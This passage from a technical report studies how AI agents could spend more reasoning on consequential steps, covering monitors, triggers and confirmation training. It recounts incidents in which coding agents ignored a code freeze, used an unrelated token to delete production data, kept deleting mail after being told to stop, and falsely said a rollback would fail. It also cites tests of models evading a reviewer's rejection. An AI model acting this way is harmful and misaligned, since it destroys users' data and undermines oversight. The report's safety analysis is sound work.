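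Average accuracy doesn't show which problems TAB gets wrong. Jali and colleagues compared the 5,000-token version with an untrained model that set budgets from the same conversation history. Of 2,568 problems, TAB missed 199 that the other method solved, and solved 145 that the other method missed. TAB therefore solved 54 fewer problems overall but used well over a third fewer tokens. For an agent, though, getting other steps right would not offset a wrong deletion in production.

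### The price of spending now

A shared limit can especially penalize reasoning at late steps. If TAB's reward governed the billing task and the agent had used up its limit by step 90, the 2,000 reasoning tokens before the delete would reduce the reward by 2 points, twice what the agent earns for completing the task correctly. If the earlier steps had left 2,000 tokens unused, the same reasoning would carry no penalty. A well-trained allocator should learn to save some tokens for difficult later steps, but the reward gives it no incentive to save more for a dangerous one. A developer could set aside a reserve of tokens that only consequential steps may use.

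Budget pressure can also reduce the number of alternatives an agent considers. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, describe an agent that explores several lines of research at once and scores their progress. It picks which to extend with a probability proportional to

score^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget remaining. With two lines that score 0.8 and 0.6, the agent picks the better one 57% of the time at the start. When a quarter of the budget is left, it does so 76% of the time, and at a tenth, 95%. This is sensible for a question-answering agent that must produce an answer before its tokens run out. In the billing task, it would mean that the agent is least likely to pursue the lower-scoring possibility, such as two customers sharing an address, just before it deletes the records.

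### PORA: two runs from the same state

PORA weighs the benefit of longer reasoning at a step against an explicit penalty for using up the budget. It estimates the benefit from the paired runs described earlier, in which Yan and colleagues change only the reasoning allowance at one step. In the application and memory tests, an agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 steps. The short allowance is 128 tokens and the long one is 1,024, so eight long allowances would use the whole budget.

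Each pair gives two labels:

q = quality after long reasoning − quality after short reasoning

g = (processing after short reasoning − processing after long reasoning) / the larger of the two

Quality mostly measures whether the task succeeded. Processing covers everything from that step to the end, so g is positive if thinking longer now saves more processing on later repairs than it adds. A small neural network is trained to predict both labels from the visible history. Its inputs include how closely the results so far relate to the task, how many tool calls have failed, and whether a change to the data is still pending.

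During a real task, the network makes its predictions without running either branch, and the controller computes a score:

U = Q + 0.05 × G − p_O × O − p_H × H

Q and G are the predicted values of q and g. If U is zero or more, the controller proposes the long allowance. The remaining terms account for the budget:

O = (long allowance − short allowance) / tokens left × share of remaining steps that come after this one

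H = shortfall in tokens for giving every later step a short allowance / total budget

The prices p_O and p_H start at 0.05, and training adjusts them. At the starting prices, and ignoring any savings in processing, the gain in success rate needed to justify long reasoning varies through the task:

| | First of 20 steps | Ten steps left | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left | 8,192 | 2,000 | 1,024 |
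| O | 0.104 | 0.403 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Gain needed | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 0 |

Long reasoning before the delete raises the success rate by 0.6 percentage points. At these prices, that gain would barely justify the price of the reasoning on the first step, would not justify it with ten steps left, and would justify it again on the last step. The calculation does not include the $10,000.

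Fixed rules can also override the score. After six long allowances, the agent gets only short ones, with one possible exception for a repair. An agent that used all six on a difficult bug would have 128 tokens to think about the delete.

In one example from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the agent has to place an Amazon order from a shopping list in a note, and the allocation roughly matches the stakes. The agent got the short allowance at 15 steps, including reading the note, and the long one at five steps, including checking the cart and the final step, completing the order. Yan and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the method, and the result also depended on the fixed rules. The agent got the long allowances because work was unfinished, not because money was involved, but a pending change to data is at least a clue to higher stakes.

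### How much of the gain comes from allocation

Yan and colleagues compared PORA with six other systems that control reasoning or search. On most tests, they also ran PORA's agent with the allowance fixed at short or long.

| Success rate | Tasks | Best other system | PORA's agent, always short | PORA's agent, always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 417 | 27.3% | – | – | 30.9% |
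| BFCL memory, key-value | 155 | 44.5% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| BFCL memory, vector | 155 | 49.7% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| BFCL memory, summaries | 155 | 63.9% | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 126 | 73.0% | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| τ-bench retail | 40 | 72.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 95.6% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

BFCL memory tests whether an agent can retrieve facts from earlier conversations, using three kinds of storage. PORA beat the best other system by 17.4 to 32.9 points, but most of the lead came from parts of its agent other than the per-step choice of reasoning allowance. With key-value storage, the agent was already 29.7 points ahead when it always used the short allowance, and choosing the allowance at each step added 3.2 points. With vector storage, choosing at each step added 10.3 points over always using the short allowance.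 With summary storage, always using the long allowance worked better than PORA.

Even these differences are uncertain, because the 155 questions come from only five scenarios. None of PORA's three leads over other systems is statistically significant (p = 0.25 for each after correction for multiple comparisons). When Yan and colleagues repeated the memory tests with two other models, PORA's advantage shrank. With Phi-4 on key-value storage, PORA scored 32.3%, below both always-short (33.5%) and always-long (34.2%).

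On τ-bench retail, the test most like a setting where an agent can harm a customer, PORA completed 29 of 40 tasks and tied with two other systems. One of them, Forest-of-Thought, used 98.4 million tokens, while PORA used 3.3 million. But PORA's agent also used about 3.3 million tokens with either of two allowances that stayed fixed across steps, and it completed 28 tasks each time. Choosing the allowance at each step therefore accounts for almost none of the token savings over Forest-of-Thought.

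The small training sets are one reason to doubt that PORA has learned much about when to reason. The AppWorld controller has 4,960 adjustable parameters. Yan and colleagues fitted it first on 12 pairs of runs and then on 10 more, and short and long reasoning led to different quality in only two of those 10. They fitted each memory controller in the main tests on 24 pairs from artificial tasks.

The evidence is better for programming, where the controller had 2,397 pairs to learn from. It solved 93 of 126 problems with half the tokens of the always-long version, which solved 92. When the researchers shuffled the labels across states, the controller solved only 83, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that an allocator can learn from same-state comparisons given enough data. The same check lowered a memory controller's performance by only 2.6 points, well within the noise.

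### Adding harm to the outcome

PORA's labels would record a wrong delete as a failed task, the same as an order for the wrong colour of shirt. Wrong deletes would also be too rare to appear in most pairs. If the error rate were 1% after short reasoning and 0.4% after long reasoning, and runs were independent, the two branches would differ in about 1.4% of pairs. Even if all 24 pairs in a memory-sized training set came from this one step, there would be a 71% chance that none showed a difference. In 28% of the pairs that did differ, the long branch would be the one that failed, so a single informative pair could easily teach the controller to favour short reasoning at this step.

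PORA's design does have a natural place for harm, because each branch runs to the end and its consequences are there to measure. In a simulated database, an evaluator could compare the final records with the correct ones and put a price on every customer wrongly deleted. The new label would be the damage in dollars after short reasoning minus the damage after long reasoning. With D as its predicted value and V as the value of a completed task, the score becomes

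U = Q + 0.05 × G + D/V − p_O × O − p_H × H

For the delete, D should be $60. If a completed task is worth $100, the new term adds 0.60 to the score, which is about 28 times the budget price when ten steps remain. The delete would then qualify for long reasoning at any point in the task, although a developer would also have to exempt such steps from the limit of six long allowances.

Harm needs a separate term because PORA can only predict quality differences between −1 and 1, and a $10,000 loss would count as −100 on this scale. Scaling all values down so that the loss fits would bring the expected benefit of reasoning before the delete back to 0.006, and the penalty for using the budget would often outweigh it.

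Measuring D directly takes the 3,000 or so pairs of runs mentioned earlier. That figure is the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

If every error causes the same loss, the loss cancels out of the formula, so higher stakes make the answer more valuable but no easier to measure. Each run covers the 11 steps from the delete to the end of the task and costs $1.21 at the average price per step in the coding sessions described earlier. The 6,000 runs needed for one kind of step would cost about $7,300.

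Stopping each run when the delete command finishes would lower the cost of getting the number to about $670. If nobody can undo the delete, the damage is already complete at that point. But the shortened runs would no longer show how the delete affected the rest of the task.

Choosing the test cases would help even more. Suppose the agent makes errors only when the list contains a shared email address, which is true of 5% of lists, and that it gets those lists wrong 20% of the time after short reasoning and 8% after long. The overall error rates are still 1% and 0.4%, but a developer who tests only lists with shared addresses needs only about 130 pairs. Multiplying the measured difference by 5% then gives the difference in ordinary use. This method works only for hazards the developer already knows about.

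It would also make sense for an allocator to start with long reasoning wherever the possible loss is large, and to shorten it only if enough runs show that it doesn't help. Statistical proof isn't needed first, because needless reasoning before a delete wastes very little compared with the possible loss. ARES has the opposite default, selecting low effort if low effort passes three attempts.

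## Triggers that judge consequence

To reserve long reasoning for potentially damaging steps, an agent program needs a trigger, which is a rule or classifier that picks out those steps. A trigger may be as simple as a search for the word "DELETE", or it may be a neural network that scores each proposed action. How accurate it has to be depends on how likely damage must be to justify extra reasoning.

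### How likely is likely enough

Suppose a step has a probability q of being consequential. In the running example, 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost $0.04. They are worth $60 at a step like the production delete and $0.01 at a step like the edit on the scratch branch. On average, the reasoning pays if

q × $60 + (1 − q) × $0.01 > $0.04

Solving for q gives 0.03/59.99, or about 1 in 2,000. The program should therefore trigger longer reasoning even at a step that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

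The threshold rises if someone is waiting. Generating 2,000 tokens takes 25 seconds, which is $0.42 of a worker's time at $60 an hour. That brings the total cost to $0.46 and the threshold to about 1 in 130. The size of the loss matters just as much. If a wrong delete cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold would be about 1 in 200 with nobody waiting and 1 in 13 with someone waiting.

### Lists and labels

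The simplest trigger is a list of dangerous commands. Before running a call, the program searches its text for patterns such as DELETE, DROP TABLE or "rm -rf", which removes a folder and everything in it. The search takes almost no time and needs no training. It would mark the production delete, but it would also mark the same statement on a test copy and miss a delete inside a script called "cleanup".

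A list can also name effects instead of commands. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes the instructions for Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. Operator must ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before adding items to a cart. Adding an item and submitting the order may each take one click, so a list of commands couldn't distinguish them. The drawback is that a model has to interpret an instruction like this, whereas an ordinary program can check commands against a list.

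A tool's developer can judge its consequences in advance by labeling it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers attach hints that a tool is read-only or destructive. OpenAI says such labels can determine which tool calls need approval in Codex. An agent program could also use them to decide which calls need longer reasoning.

A label is only as reliable as the developer who wrote it, and it applies to every use of the tool. A database tool that accepts any statement has the same label whether it is counting customer records or deleting them. Developers can make the labels more informative by splitting such a tool into one that can only read and another that can delete.

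### Arguments and surroundings

The stakes depend on what a call acts on, so a better rule checks the arguments and the target environment. For the delete, the program could check whether the database address belongs to production or to a test copy. It could also count the records that match the delete condition with a read-only query, and check the time of the last backup. It might then flag any statement that changes production data if the last backup is more than an hour old.

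Codex applies a general version of this idea. It runs commands in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. Actions that the sandbox allows run without review. Actions that need approval include commands that ask for wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. These rules depend on where an action has its effects, not on how hard it was to write.

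The method works only if the sandbox boundary separates low-stakes actions from high-stakes ones. If the sandbox already has write access to the production database, the delete crosses no boundary and doesn't trigger the rule.

### Scoring the action in context

When a Codex action crosses the boundary, Auto-review can send it to a second agent, along with the recent context. OpenAI says this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists risky actions, including sending private data to untrusted destinations and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. The last criterion is close to this report's definition of stakes.

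In this mode, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than when people approve actions manually, according to OpenAI. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports second-hand that the reviewer approves 99.1% of the actions it receives and that 99.93% of all actions go ahead. These figures imply that about 8% of all actions reach the reviewer and that it rejects about 7 in every 10,000 of all actions.

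Vaughan also reports that the reviewer catches 99.3% of prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads) but only 90.3% of overeager actions. A careless production delete is more like an overeager action than an attack, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often the reviewer would catch one.

Auto-review outputs a verdict, but applying a threshold such as 1 in 130 requires a probability. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates one from the current state of the task. It describes the state with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one state followed another in past runs. In the paper's example, when the agent was in the kitchen and the stove was off, the stove came on next in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. Chaining such probabilities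 gives the chance that the agent will never reach a state that an expert has defined as unsafe. The monitor intervenes when this chance falls below a chosen threshold.

In the billing task, the agent might have a connection to production, permission to write and a list of records to remove. If 30 of 150 past runs in this state changed production data at the next step, the chance of a consequential step is 20%. Some dangerous transitions may never appear in the past runs, so Wang and colleagues add a small constant to the count of every valid transition. Otherwise the monitor would give those missing transitions a probability of zero.

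*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the action that the agent has drafted. It uses a small network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the trajectory, so the computation per check doesn't grow with the number of steps. The whole check takes 25 milliseconds per call on average. The network produces an immediate-hazard score for the action itself and a prefix-risk score for danger that has built up over the trajectory. In the paper's example of this build-up, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each action looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

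To train the prefix-risk score, they label the hazardous step 1 and give the steps shortly before it

exp(−(steps until the hazard − 1) / ρ)

where ρ controls how quickly the label fades. With ρ = 2, for instance, the labels one, two and three steps before the hazard are 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

During a task, DreamGuard combines the immediate-hazard score h with two averages of the prefix-risk score, a long-running one (m) and a recent one (w). If all three have full weight, the combined score is

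S = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 − w)

Values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 combine to give 0.79, so several weak signals can produce a high combined score. A high immediate-hazard score blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold. An agent program could use the hold to trigger more reasoning.

DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe long trajectories. But its training labels record only whether a hazard occurs, so a deleted draft and a deleted customer table would both be labeled 1. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe trajectories, which limits false alarms but doesn't account for the size of the loss. To use DreamGuard's score in the break-even rule, a developer would have to check that it behaves like a probability and multiply it by an estimate of the loss.

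### Before or after the agent drafts the call

A trigger that fires before the model chooses its next call can use only the instruction, the history, the latest result and the available tools. ProbGuard works this way, and so does a rule that flags every step while a production connection is open. This timing lets the model do its extra reasoning while it is still deciding whether to delete anything.

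The disadvantage is that most steps in a risky situation are harmless. If the agent makes 15 calls with the production connection open and only one is a delete, the other 14 are false alarms. They waste about $0.42 in tokens, or $6.25 if the worker, who is paid $60 an hour, has to wait. Either cost is acceptable when reasoning before the delete is worth $60.

A trigger that fires on a drafted call can use the exact statement and its target, so it should produce fewer false alarms. But returning the call to the model adds a step that costs about $0.11. This raises the threshold from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 430, not counting the delay.

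By then the model has also chosen an action, and it may persist with that choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which each run begins just after a reviewer, Auto-review, has rejected an agent's action and told it not to try anything similar. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a very similar command. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, never did. In a second test, the obstacle came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, although most of these situations had low stakes.

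A request to think again is weaker than a rejection, so an agent may be even more likely to repeat its call. Repeating it is usually right, because 99% of the production deletes in the running example are already correct. To help the agent reconsider, the program can return the facts that triggered the alarm, such as "production database, 412 records, no recent backup", with a note that cancelling is acceptable.

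Developers can also combine the two kinds of trigger. If the early one misses 20% of consequential steps, the later one misses 5%, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same step only 1% of the time. The actual rate is probably higher, because some consequential steps resemble routine ones, and both triggers may miss those.

### Misses and false alarms over a whole task

In a 200-step task with one consequential step, a trigger that marks 95% of consequential steps and 5% of routine ones will raise about ten false alarms on average (199 × 0.05 = 9.95). Over 10,000 such trajectories, it will miss about 500 consequential steps.

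More than nine in ten alarms are false because routine steps are so much more common than consequential ones. Even so, a marked step has an 8.7% chance of being consequential, far above either threshold. An unmarked step has a chance of about 1 in 3,800, below both. The program should therefore follow the trigger in both cases.

The table compares the net value per trajectory of giving long reasoning to every step and to marked steps only.

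| Where the agent reasons at length | Counting tokens only | Counting tokens and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | $53.99 | −$29.34 |
| Marked steps | $56.66 | $52.12 |

These figures leave out the cost of re-reading, which would be about $16 if the agent reasoned at length at every step and less than $1 if it did so only at marked steps. A trigger saves some money when nobody is waiting for the agent, and turns a loss into a gain when someone is.

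The 500 misses in 10,000 trajectories would lead to about three wrong deletes, costing $30,000, that longer reasoning would have prevented. The 99,500 false alarms waste about $3,000 in tokens, or $44,000 if each one delays a worker. Raising the share of consequential steps caught from 95% to 99% is worth $2.40 per trajectory. That would cover the cost of 80 more false alarms per trajectory at token prices, but only five if each one delays a worker. An agent that runs overnight should therefore have a much more sensitive trigger than one that a person is watching.

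### Training a model to trigger itself

A separate trigger would be unnecessary if the model could recognise a consequential step and start reasoning by itself. To train this, developers could pair each step that people have labelled as consequential with a harmless step that looks almost the same.

| Consequential step | Harmless match |
|---|---|
| Deleting records from the production database | Deleting the same records from a test copy |
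| Submitting an order | Adding the item to a cart |
| Reverting the user's edits to a file | Reverting the agent's own edits |
| Creating a public link to an internal report | Creating a public link to a published report |

The model would earn a small bonus for reasoning before the consequential step in each pair and lose the same amount for reasoning at length before the matched low-stakes step. Without the matched steps, it could earn the bonus by reasoning before every deletion, which would make it no better than a trigger based on a fixed list of commands. The two steps should also be equally difficult, so that the model can't use difficulty to tell them apart.

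Rewarding reasoning directly has a practical advantage over rewarding outcomes, because wrong deletes are too rare to appear in most training batches, while the bonus applies to every attempt. However, the model may learn to write filler before dangerous calls. A judge model could reduce this risk by awarding the bonus only if the reasoning examines the target, the scope of the change and whether it is reversible.

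OpenAI has trained agents in a related behaviour, which is to ask the user to confirm consequential actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts actions by how severe the possible harm is and how easily someone could reverse it. Before OpenAI added safeguards, Operator made 13 errors on 100 typical prompts. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

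OpenAI then tested the agent with its safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it (its recall). For the next version of Operator, based on the o3 model, OpenAI (2025) used training data designed to teach the model when to ask for confirmation. Results for later models come from the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 models.

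| Confirmation score | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| o3 Operator, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The general score has stayed between 91% and 94% for 18 months. Small differences mean little, since the ChatGPT agent card gives the two versions of Operator 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than the scores in their own reports. The card also states that the agent's 91.0% understates its true rate because of limitations in the test. Scores are highest for payments and important messages, where the stakes are already clear from the type of action.

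The table doesn't include false alarms, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. A test of self-triggering would therefore need harmless matches as much as the training does.

Actions are harder to judge when their stakes depend on the target. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to revert its own changes after long tasks while protecting work that appeared to be the user's. In difficult tests, it reverted perfectly 52% of the time, up from 18% for GPT-5.4, and preserved the user's work 57% of the time, up from 53%. An agent may use the same command on its own files and the user's, so it has to remember or work out who made each change.

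Training can also reduce the need for written rules. In adversarial workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases without a written confirmation policy and 8.0% with one. The policy made little difference for Astra, which OpenAI trained to be careful with consequential actions (3.4% without it and 3.0% with it). The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gap.

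A model that has learned when to ask the user hasn't necessarily learned when to reason at length, because asking costs more. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour and checking the production delete takes two minutes, asking costs $2. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If confirmations cut the 0.4% risk that remains after long reasoning by the same proportion, asking is worth $36 at a consequential step. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the chance that a step is consequential exceeds about 1 in 18. If the chance is between 1 in 130 and 1 in 18, the agent should reason at length but not interrupt the user.

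## Consequential actions that look routine

A trigger that marks 95% of consequential steps can still miss nearly half of the ones that go wrong. This can happen when an agent is mistaken about its situation, because the mistake that makes an action dangerous also makes it look routine.

Serious damage often starts in ordinary work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) screened 16,586 public issue reports about coding models and tools such as Claude Code, and confirmed 547 safety failures during normal use. It rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 134 involved destructive operations. More than 65% happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. People tend to report the worst cases, so these figures don't measure how often agents do damage.

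### Six disguises

A dangerous call can resemble a harmless one in at least six ways. Staging, in the first row, is a test copy of a live system.

| Disguise | Example of a call | Why the stakes are high |
|---|---|---|
| Same command, different target | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE …` | The connection leads to production instead of staging |
| Damage behind a script, variable or default | `prisma migrate diff --shadow-database-url $DB_URL` | The tool empties whatever database the variable names |
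| Credential with wider rights than its name suggests | `volumeDelete`, sent with a token made for managing web domains | The token also permits deletion |
| Small changes that add up | An edit that removes 30 lines, made for the hundredth time | Together, the edits remove most of a program |
| Early choice with a late cost | `az sql db create --edition GeneralPurpose` | The database costs hundreds of dollars every month |
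| Familiar action in a changed situation | `terraform destroy` | The list of things to destroy now includes production |

The Prisma "diff" command caused an accident in July 2026. Prisma is a tool for managing databases, and the name "diff" suggests that the command only compares two versions of something. But to make the comparison, it may use a disposable "shadow" database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma, says that the tool wipes this database at the start of every run without asking. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which told the command to use a production database as the shadow database. The command reset all 22 tables.

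Slower damage is even harder to see at any one step. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code during a long debugging session, destroying 23 days of work. Another agent set up an oversized cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, at $375 a month. That is about 50 cents an hour, so the database did almost no harm on the first day. Six months later, the developer received a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30.

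A successful test can make an action look safer than it is. Channel 24's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the OpenClaw assistant on a test mailbox without trouble. In her main mailbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop.

Hostile text can also disguise an action, for example by describing a live system as a test copy.

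### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

The agent ran `npm run db:push` because the database "appeared empty", according to screenshots quoted in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. That command runs whatever script the project has saved as "db:push", so reading the command doesn't show what will happen. Scripts with this name usually change a database to match the structure described in the code. This does little harm to an empty database, but Madden warns that such commands can delete any data that no longer fits.

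But the database contained data, and SaaStr hadn't realised that the app's preview and production versions shared it. The live site's connection settings would have shown this. A row count might not have helped, because the agent's queries were already coming back empty.

The agent mistakenly believed the database was empty, but it should have left even an empty database alone, because Lemkin had declared a code freeze and given eleven warnings in capital letters.

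No published record shows what the agent reasoned before the command, or whether it reasoned at all. The Stack noted that Lemkin hadn't released his prompts or the full sequence of events. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later statement that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a model can write such an explanation from the outcome alone. The agent also told Lemkin, incorrectly, that a rollback wouldn't work, and he then recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.

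### Terraform, February 2026

Terraform builds and removes cloud infrastructure. It lists everything it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran this command on the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which offers data-engineering courses. The founder, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

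Grigorev was moving a different website to the cloud. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although Claude advised him to keep them separate. Because he had left the state file on his old computer, Terraform found no existing resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

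While the agent was deleting them, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then said it would use `terraform destroy`, because "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI" (Amazon's command-line tool). The command deleted the database, network, load balancers and automatic backups. Amazon restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that he couldn't see.

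Unlike the Replit case, this case includes a record of the agent's reasoning before it acted. The agent considered which method was neater, but not what the state file now contained. Grigorev read the explanation, thought it "looked logical" and let the agent continue. A preview of the destroy command would have listed the course database for deletion.

Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes the accident as a chain of "small, reasonable-sounding decisions". The agent gave good advice at the start, but by the time it ran the command, it was wrong about what the command would delete.

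### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published the call in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at the hosting company Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also let the agent delete the volume with the production data. The backups were lost along with the volume.

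When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether other environments used the volume. Crane didn't publish any of the agent's reasoning from before the deletion, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the agent considered the question at the time. Looking up the volume's ID would have shown what the volume stored, and checking the token's permissions would have shown what the token allowed.

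The agent also had a written rule against destructive actions, but the wording it quoted covers only "destructive/irreversible git commands", and deleting a volume isn't a git command. The rule could help only if the agent saw that the same concern applied.

Crane claims that every Railway token has full rights. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, listing narrower tokens but conceding that the token creation process didn't make clear which to choose. Abdelwahab also acknowledges that the API deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard waited 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

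### Why the misses are correlated

In all three accidents, the agent seems to have mistaken something valuable for something expendable. If it had been right, the call would have done little damage, and long deliberation would have been a waste. The mistake therefore led to the harmful call and also made that call seem not to need deliberation.

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 deletes on the production database and 100 are wrong. In 60 of those, the agent knows the database is live but overlooks shared email addresses. In the other 40, it thinks it is testing a draft of the delete on a test copy. If the agent itself decides which deletes need careful deliberation, it might flag 95% of them but none that it believes are tests. It would then miss at least 40 of the 100 wrong deletes, compared with about 5 if its misses were random.

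| Cause of the wrong delete | Wrong deletes | Marked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks shared addresses | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Thinks it is on the test copy | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 43 |

If the trigger had missed deletes at random, it would have left only five of the wrong ones unmarked. A developer who tested it on production deletes in general would still measure 95%, so the test should count wrong deletes separately.

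More reasoning won't fix a mistaken belief if the agent reasons from the same false information. A second model may not catch the mistake either, because in the transcript the agent appears to be tidying up duplicates. The same thing happened to Grigorev, who was supervising the task. He hadn't noticed the agent unpacking the old folder, so its explanation sounded right to him. A reviewer is more likely to help if it can see something the agent hasn't, such as the actual contents of the state file.

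The agents could recognise the damage once they had the facts. According to Antipov, Claude Opus 5 stopped unprompted to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. This suggests that a lookup before the command could have helped, although a wrong address is much harder to notice than the empty table that results.

### Treating unknown effects as consequential

An agent program can flag every call whose effects it can't determine, even if nothing about the call looks dangerous. It would let file searches and scratch-branch edits through, but flag unfamiliar scripts and requests that use a newly found credential. This rule would have flagged the damaging calls at Replit and PocketOS, and also the Terraform command if the program treated an unread state file as unknown.

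This produces many false alarms. The billing task includes 30 test runs, and each executes a script that could in principle do anything. Long reasoning before all 30 would cost $1.20 in tokens and take over 12 minutes in total. Asking the user each time would cost $60, at the earlier estimate of $2 per confirmation.

People soon switch off alarms like these. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out that third-party tools need human approval for every action until a team puts them on an allowlist, which removes that protection. When an agent can't tell what effect an action will have, it should therefore look it up first and ask only if that doesn't settle it. A developer can also run the tests in a sandbox without production credentials, so that they can't reach live data.

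### Looking up the target

An extra read-only lookup costs about $0.11. If deleting the wrong target would cost $10,000 and the lookup always catches the mistake, it pays for itself when the chance of that mistake is above about 1 in 90,000. In the example above, 40 of the 10,000 production deletes had the wrong target, so the lookup would be worth up to $40 per delete. The program should require it before every deletion, including those the agent thinks are on a test copy, because an agent that is sure of its target won't choose to check.

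A partial lookup can be worse than none if it makes the agent more confident. In September 2026, Claude Code was cleaning up a test copy with 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to files stored elsewhere. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that these junctions led to the developer's live files. According to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, the agent's cleanup script protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. Both articles rely on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

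The lookup also has to come just before the call. If the agent had checked the Terraform state file before unpacking the old folder, it would have found only the duplicates.

### Adding up risk over steps

A program can keep running totals of lines removed, records changed or money committed. If an agent deletes 30 lines per edit, a limit of 100 lines per edit will never stop it, even though after 114 edits it will have deleted about as many lines as in Al Hasan and Biswas's example (3,421). A limit of 500 lines for the whole task would flag the 17th edit.

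For recurring charges, the program should count the likely total rather than the first hour's price. The oversized database would cost $4,500 over a year, which would probably justify a check before the agent created it.

Keeping these totals takes almost no computing, but the limits are hard to set. An agent removing an obsolete module may have good reason to delete thousands of lines, and a limit of 500 would interrupt it. The program can reduce these interruptions by resetting the count after a verified backup. A running total does not protect against a single call like the PocketOS deletion.

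### Keeping the judgement outside the acting model

The system that carries out an action can check it against its own records, so the check doesn't have to repeat the agent's mistake. In Prisma 8, each database carries a marker that records its current structure, and the tool refuses a migration (a change of structure) planned for a different structure. Madden is promoting a new product, but he concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the database credentials from connecting to it directly. Prisma 8 also lacks some older features, so switching may take a team more work than the upgrade itself.

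Warnings offer weaker protection, especially when they include instructions for overriding them. Madden quotes one with instructions for the user to add `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish its task may treat that as the next instruction.

After the Terraform accident, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, which uses up some of the time an agent is supposed to save. He also has a program build a fresh copy of the database from the backup each night and test it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes of computing and adds storage costs.

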